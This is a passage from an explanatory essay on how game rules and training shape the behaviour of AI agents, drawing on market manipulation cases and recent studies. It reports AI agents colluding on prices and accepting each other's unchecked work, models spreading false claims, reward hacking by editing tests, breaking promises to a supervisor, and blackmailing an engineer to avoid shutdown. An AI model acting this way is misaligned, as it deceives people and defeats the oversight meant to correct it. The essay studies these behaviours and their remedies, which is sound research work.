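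In March 2011, the operator asked the regulator to block this. In April, the firm began bidding −$30 for the last hours of the day and $999 for the two hours after midnight. A power plant can't stop instantly, so the operator had to keep buying while the plant slowed down, paying $999 when the market price was about $12.

In 2012, the firm used a similar trick with plants that had to run for at least 24 hours. It bid low for the three hours before midnight and high for the next day, and often got paid twice the estimated cost for the remaining 21 hours. Its bidding led grid operators in California and the Midwest to request five rule changes. The firm began 10 of its 12 strategies while the regulator was already investigating.

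The firm told the operator's market monitor that it wanted its plants to be scheduled and to respond to real-time prices. Its California bids were within the permitted limits. But in the Midwest, it raised one plant's minimum running time from 4 hours to 20, which its own compliance staff called a violation. The firm paid a $285 million penalty and gave up $125 million in alleged profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

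### Matching prices through a public list

AI agents can also find a new way to coordinate after a designer removes one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

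The researchers then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny.

Anthropic calls the matching prices collusion, but it reports no profits or price levels for this part of the experiment. Sellers with equal costs would also match prices if they competed all the way down to cost. Copies of one model may also choose the same number independently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. Researchers could test these explanations by forcing one agent to cut its price and watching how the others respond, as Tran and Yu did with their pricing models.

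A designer also can't count on agents to turn down a private channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), ten of twelve models accepted secret tools in at least 98% of offers, even though the offers described the tools as unfair to others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused a secret communication channel when it was described that way but always accepted it when the wording was neutral.

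### Collusion after the rewards stop

The repairs above failed because participants found another profitable option. Agents may also continue an old behavior after it stops being profitable. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with two language-model agents that check each other's work.

In each episode, each agent tests a different piece of code and records whether it has a bug. The agents then exchange two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters and decide whether to accept each other's answer. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log, a record of every tool the other used. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit in the messages, so an agent following the rules must always reject.

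The rewards favor accepting. An agent earns 10 points for accepting a correct answer or rejecting an incorrect one, and another 10 if the other agent makes the right decision about its answer. When both answers are correct, each agent therefore earns 20 points if both accept and nothing if both reject. Cahyono counts an episode as collusion if both accept.

The experiment used three models, with two copies of the same model in each pair. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history, collecting 15 histories per model and 45 in all. He then resumed each history several times with a different change, so that he could compare the changes on the same pair. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards:

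| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Rewards stop without notice** | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| **Rewards stop with notice** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **10-point penalty, unexplained** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **10-point penalty with an audit message** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **Rewards stop and both memories wiped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

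Pairs that had received no rewards never colluded. Rewards were needed to start the behavior, but the agents' record of past episodes was enough to sustain it. One DeepSeek agent wrote that the reward was no longer paid and that it should follow the rules, but accepted anyway.

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, and the audit message, which named the violation, clearly worked on only one model. But the penalty was too small to be a good test, since two agents with correct answers still earned 20 − 10 = 10 points each if both accepted and nothing if both rejected. The results after the notice are better evidence of persistence, because accepting no longer earned anything.

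Replacing one agent did not solve the problem either. When rewards stopped, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its decisions, in the order of the table. When rewards continued, collusion often returned. It appeared within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs with one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 runs with two fresh ones. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

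Removing part of the memory usually left the collusion in place. For GPT-6-Luna, removing past messages ended it, but removing private notes only lowered it to 66%. DeepSeek's collusion stayed near 100% whichever part was removed.

Repairing the channel worked immediately. Cahyono told agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Experienced agents accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models, and agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

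"Collusion" is a harsh word for some of this behavior. Cahyono thinks it is reasonable for agents to accept a summary when the rule is impossible to follow, and objects only to their continuing to do so later. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, colluding agents never lied to an auditor to protect their partners. In 27 cases where work was wrong and the agents had been told it might be, they accepted it only twice.

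The persistence of collusion may also depend on the task. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, the notice reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes, though that pilot used only five histories. The main experiment included only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, so its collusion rates may be higher than those of agents in general.

### Searching for exploits before launch

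Designers would have less to repair if they could provoke bad behavior before launch. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that starts from a description of a behavior, such as betrayal. The system picks suitable games from a catalog of 135 or writes new ones, then changes the rules, the opponents or the player's instructions to create an opportunity for that behavior. It uses language models and automatic checks to determine whether the player tried it.

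Gu and colleagues tested five models on 204 of these scenarios. For 60 of the scenarios, they could also run a matching game without the changes:

| Behavior | Episodes with an attempt | Change from the matching game (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | 79.6% | +14.7 |
| **Deception** | 54.8% | +5.9 |
| **Betrayal** | 49.7% | +9.4 |
| **Sabotage** | 43.1% | +16.0 |
| **Exploitation of loopholes** | 30.3% | +20.0 |
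| **Covert coordination** | 13.3% | −0.2 |
| **Average** | 45.2% | +10.9 |

The increase for loopholes is based on only seven comparisons, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 44 points. Covert coordination didn't increase, possibly because some scenarios included an instruction not to act secretly, so that any coordination would clearly be covert.

Anthropic's agents coordinated almost immediately when they had a private channel, so a low score from a tool like Fig is weak evidence that agents won't coordinate in a different game. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the search covers only known games and games that language models can invent and build. The search costs about $210 per behavior, not including the cost of running the tests.

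A designer wants to find loopholes in existing rules, but Fig often creates a loophole and tests whether a model will use it. Designers could import their own environments into Fig as games, but the experiments don't show how many unknown exploits it would find there. Predicting behavior from the rules is still hard. The best of several predictors was only slightly more accurate on new games than one that always guessed each behavior's average rate.

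### Removing a cause or penalizing a symptom

California's experience with JPMorgan lets us compare the two approaches. When the operator needs a particular plant to keep the grid reliable, its owner can ask for almost any price, so a rule for these situations paid the market rate instead of the bid. JPMorgan was bidding up to $1,000 per megawatt-hour. According to California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013), the rule avoided $227 million in excess costs in 2012, almost all of it from JPMorgan's plants.

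The penalty came later and depended on a long investigation. Suppose the firm's extra profit was the $125 million it gave up. If it expected to keep this amount when nobody caught it and to pay a $285 million penalty when somebody did, the scheme would have been worth trying as long as the chance of getting caught was below

125 ÷ (125 + 285) = about 30%.

In the Los Angeles Times article *JPMorgan settles energy market rigging case for $410 million*, a consumer advocate said the settlement almost felt like "the cost of doing business". The operator's director of market monitoring disagreed and said he wouldn't dismiss its size.

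However, the main advantage of penalties is that they can cover conduct nobody foresaw. The regulator didn't need a rule against each of JPMorgan's strategies because it could use a general ban on manipulation. The order quotes the regulator's earlier explanation that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". A trainer can write a similar ban into a reward only if something can reliably recognize violations, and no formula could do that in Gran Turismo.

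Removing the cause of an unwanted behavior may also remove something useful. Without payments to cover their bids, power plants could lose money when the grid operator needs them. Hiding the public price list might make it harder for sellers to coordinate, but buyers use it to compare prices. In VCG auctions, removing the incentive to bid under false names can mean that items sometimes go to bidders who don't value them most.

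The designer must also identify the right cause. In Cahyono's experiment, the cause was easy to find because the message limit was built into the game. In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents still gained from high prices and could still see one another's prices after the private channel was gone, even though the channel had looked like the cause.

Wiping the agents' memories leaves the reward and the impossible rule in place, so collusion can start again. In Cahyono's experiment, the wipe came after the rewards had stopped, and it worked because the agents' habits were in their transcripts. If training had built the habits into the model itself, the designer would have to retrain the model or restore an earlier copy.

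Designers should therefore test repairs on agents that have already used the exploit. Fresh agents in Cahyono's game followed the rule when there was no reward for breaking it, so a test on them alone would have suggested that stopping the reward was enough.

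## Does behavior learned under good rules carry over to other settings?

An auctioneer needs bidders to behave well only during the auction. If a government's auction rules stop a phone company from signaling to its rivals, the government has what it wanted, whatever the company does in the rest of its business. Someone who trains an agent in a simulated auction usually doesn't care who wins, but wants to use the agent afterward, often in places where no rule rewards good behavior.

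An agent can behave well in a game without having a lasting disposition to do so, meaning a tendency that carries over to new situations. Suppose an agent has trained in Vickrey's second-price auction until it always bids its true value. It may have learned to repeat the number it was given as the item's value, to earn as much as possible, or to be honest. All three produce the same bids, because honest bidding is also the most profitable choice.

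Now the agent has to sell a laptop with a failing battery, and the buyer asks whether anything is wrong with it. An honest agent mentions the battery, while an agent that learned to maximize profit keeps quiet if it expects to get away with it. An agent that learned only to repeat a number has no relevant training. The better the auction's rules are, the harder it is to tell from an agent's bids which of the three it is.

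*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a known case from a video game. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of going for the coin. A trainer can discover this only by moving the coin.

To test whether behavior carries over, an experiment has to put the model in a setting that training did not include and compare it with the same model before training or with one trained differently. To show that the model is disposed to behave well, the model must also have no information suggesting that good behavior in the test earns a reward. Few experiments meet both conditions, and fewer still involve competing agents.

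### Competing for customers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. Another language model played an audience of 20 people, who explained what they thought of both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the message that most of the audience chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

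They tested the trained models on products, candidates and stories that had not appeared in training. GPT-4o compared each message with the original product description, biography or article and looked for false or harmful content. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
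| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou also found that both models used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behavior more often in posts. The populist share of Qwen's campaign statements, for example, rose from 26.7% to 29.9%.

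The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger and more regular than it was. Its "188.6% more disinformation" refers to Qwen's disinformation rate on social media, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3-point gain, Llama's false claims rose by only 5.7% in relative terms. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so competition for an audience doesn't always increase deception.

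People also preferred the new pitches, choosing the trained Llama's product description over the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This shows that the pitches had become more persuasive, but not that the false claims were the reason.

Much of the problem lay in the rules. The audience saw only the messages, so the writer faced no penalty for a false claim that made a product more attractive. A designer who holds the second view would fix this by letting buyers check claims or return products. El and Zou also tested the models on tasks close to their training. A model that learned to sell electronics was tested on selling other electronics, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would also deceive people about something else.

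### Reasoning skills from games

Competition can also teach skills that are useful elsewhere. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, three-card poker and a simple negotiation game, in each of which one player's gain was the other's loss. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, without having trained them on any such questions.

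A single model played both sides, but the sides can be unequal. Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a win by the first player is weaker evidence that it played well. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the reward for each role in each game, and trained the model on its reward minus that average. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 training steps, and the benefits outside the games disappeared.

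The average scores on the eight tests were:

| Version of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Before training** | 34.0% |
| **Imitating 25,000 games by a larger model** | 39.7% |
| **Self-play on poker only** | 43.4% |
| **Self-play on all three games** | 44.5% |

Poker alone produced most of the gain. Liu and colleagues found examples of the models applying habits from the games to mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

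Imitation produced more than half of the improvement without any competition, although it relied on a stronger model as the example. The gain also depended on the starting model. Qwen3-8B-Base rose by 10.1 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, rose by only 2. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from learning to reason through a question at all, since base models have had little practice at it.

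These tests measure ability, so they can't show whether the games changed the models' conduct. Poker rewards bluffing, so a model trained on it could become more willing to mislead people while also getting better at mathematics.

### Permitting the exploit

The models in the remaining experiments did not train against one another, so the results are only indirect evidence about competitive training. The experiments do test behavior in situations less like the training tasks.

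In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating, such as by tampering with the tests that check its code. Højmark and colleagues summarize this and related work as showing that training on open cheating made models misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. An exploit that looks harmless in one environment can therefore cause problems outside it.

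One remedy, called inoculation prompting, leaves the exploit in place and changes the instructions to permit it. Suppose a model can't solve a programming task but can pass the tests by editing them. If the instructions forbid editing, only attempts that disobey earn reward, so training strengthens whatever made the model disobey. If the instructions allow editing, the model still learns the exploit, but it can earn the reward without disobeying. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the aim as helping aligned motivations earn close to the highest possible reward, so that training is less likely to replace them.

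Permitting an exploit would not help in an auction. If the FCC had announced that bidders could send messages in the last three digits of their bids, they would have kept sending them, and the government would still have lost money. Permission helps a trainer only because the trainer cares less about the exploit than about what the agent learns from it. Cahyono's code-checking agents were in a similar position to the model that must disobey, since they could earn points only by breaking a rule that was impossible to follow. A trainer would do better to rewrite that rule before rewarding agents in the game.

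Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as partial and note that it can still lead to unwanted behavior elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can make misbehavior seem to be gone when certain contexts still trigger it. For example, a model that learned to cheat when it had permission might cheat again when a user's request happens to resemble that permission.

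### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn to pursue the score itself, which comes from a grader, usually a program or another model. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want.

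To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed. They wrote documents describing what the grader rewards and what someone else, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the copies then behave differently, the beliefs must be the cause. The researchers didn't simply put the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe it or might recognize it as a test.

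The main subjects were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Saved version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
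| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

One set of documents favored finishing the task and the other favored honesty, and each described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The difference between the two sets in how often the model broke its promise grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The late version broke its promise about as often after reading the documents about finishing the task as it did before reading any. The documents about honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises, despite the leadership's stated preference for finishing the task.

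The researchers also tested matters of taste, such as whether to put text in double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed style over other people's. When the documents contrasted two parties other than the grader, their effect stayed flat or changed much less, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

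Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for a version that had learned reward hacking.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so they show what rewards for ability can produce on their own rather than how the released model behaves.

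If the effect occurs in competitive training, it would weaken the case for relying on rules. In a game, the rules determine the score, as a grader would. A reward-seeking agent would behave well in an environment with good rules, then look for whatever is scoring it in the next one. The trainer could infer little from its good record about how it would behave where nothing seems to be scoring it.

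### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

A trainer who finds that an agent runs to the right instead of collecting the coin can put the coin in different places. The same approach may fail against reward-seeking, because an agent that aims at the reward does well wherever the trainer puts the coin.

*Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a simplified mathematical model of training, hypothesizes that variety may even make reward-seeking more likely.

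Suppose a trainer can run 1,000 games. If all of them use one environment, the agent can spend every game practicing a trick that works only there. If the trainer spreads the games evenly over 100 environments, each such trick gets only 10 games of practice. But a habit of working out what the scorer rewards may be useful in every environment. If practice in one environment is half as useful in another, the habit gets the equivalent of 10 + 0.5 × 990 = 505 games of practice for each environment.

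The essay develops this argument more fully with a model in which an agent either reasons about the reward or relies on skills specific to the environment. The agent can get better at both approaches, and training makes the more successful one more common. Learning in one environment partly carries over to the others.

In a single environment, reward-seeking wins out over a skill specific to that environment if it starts out more successful and the skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the skill. Adding environments increases the benefit of behavior that carries over between them, so enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. On logarithmic scales, the number of environments needed rises in roughly a straight line as the starting probability of reward-seeking falls.

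The result depends on reasoning about reward giving an advantage on average and carrying over at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other, which the essay calls "probably pretty unrealistic". Measurements from real training could test arguments like this one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

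The essay's argument applies to good habits as well as bad ones. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also works almost everywhere and isn't reward-seeking. Honesty could spread in the same way if it were rewarded in every environment, although a reward-seeking agent would then be honest too. Varying partners and kitchens in the cooking game produced agents that cooperated better with strangers. The argument is no reason to stop doing this, but it is a reason to also check whether the agent has learned to cook with others or to satisfy the scorer.

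### Teaching the reasons for good behavior

Developers have had some success teaching conduct that carries over to other settings, mostly by methods other than rewarding it in a game. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses unethical behavior by Anthropic's Claude models in fictional tests. The tests give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests.

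The researchers first tried training on the problem directly. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests, then trained Claude to imitate about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation. Claude still gave in 15% of the time. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling this data lowered it to about 1%.

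Training on scenarios similar to these tests lowered scores on them but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of other situations. It also made the tests less useful, because a model could pass them and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

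Training worked better on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and Claude gives a thoughtful answer. Claude itself is never tempted and takes no action. Three million words and word fragments of this material improved the test scores as much as 85 million from scenarios that resembled the tests, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

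Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also helped, although neither resembled the tests. In one experiment, the two together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The documents a model has already read can also change what it learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values, then trained them on identical examples of good behavior. The models generalized different values from those examples. As with the honest bidder, the same conduct fits several dispositions, but here the trainer can influence which one the model learns.

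Good conduct taught through rewards can also carry over to other settings. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness improved models on several other tests of alignment. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model behaved better in subjects it had not been trained on and was harder to corrupt with prompts that asked it to play a bad character. The results were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien attribute this to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve.

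### Testing for carry-over after competition

None of this shows whether good competitive rules produce good conduct elsewhere. El and Zou's rules rewarded persuasion whether or not it was honest, and Liu and colleagues tested reasoning rather than conduct. The closest evidence on conduct is discouraging. Tran and Yu's training forced pricing agents into price wars, but afterward the agents mostly engaged in price wars only in similar situations.

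A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one in auctions where honest reports earn the most and the other in auctions where misreporting earns more. Both would then sell the laptop with the failing battery, with no mention of a score. If the first copy disclosed the fault more often than the original model did, its honesty would have carried over. If only the second copy changed, good rules would have prevented harm without making the model more honest in the laptop sale.

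The researchers could then repeat Højmark and colleagues' procedure by teaching copies of the honest model that their grader rewards closing the sale. A copy that still disclosed the fault would have something more like a disposition to disclose faults, while one that stopped would have learned to follow the score.

The auctions alone may produce a weak result. In a strategy-proof auction, a bidder never loses by being honest, so the agent gets no practice at giving up a gain to be honest. Changing the auction so that honesty lowered the bidder's payoff would only reward lying, unless the trainer added a separate reward for honesty. That reward would make honesty profitable again, and the agent could, as before, learn either to be honest or to earn reward.

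Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest training the model on explanations of why honesty matters, which an environment's rewards can't provide. A trainer could also limit how much competition changes the model by using a penalty like the one that keeps Diplomacy agents close to human play. El and Zou cite a study in which such a penalty reduced unwanted carry-over from harmful training data but also made the models perform worse.
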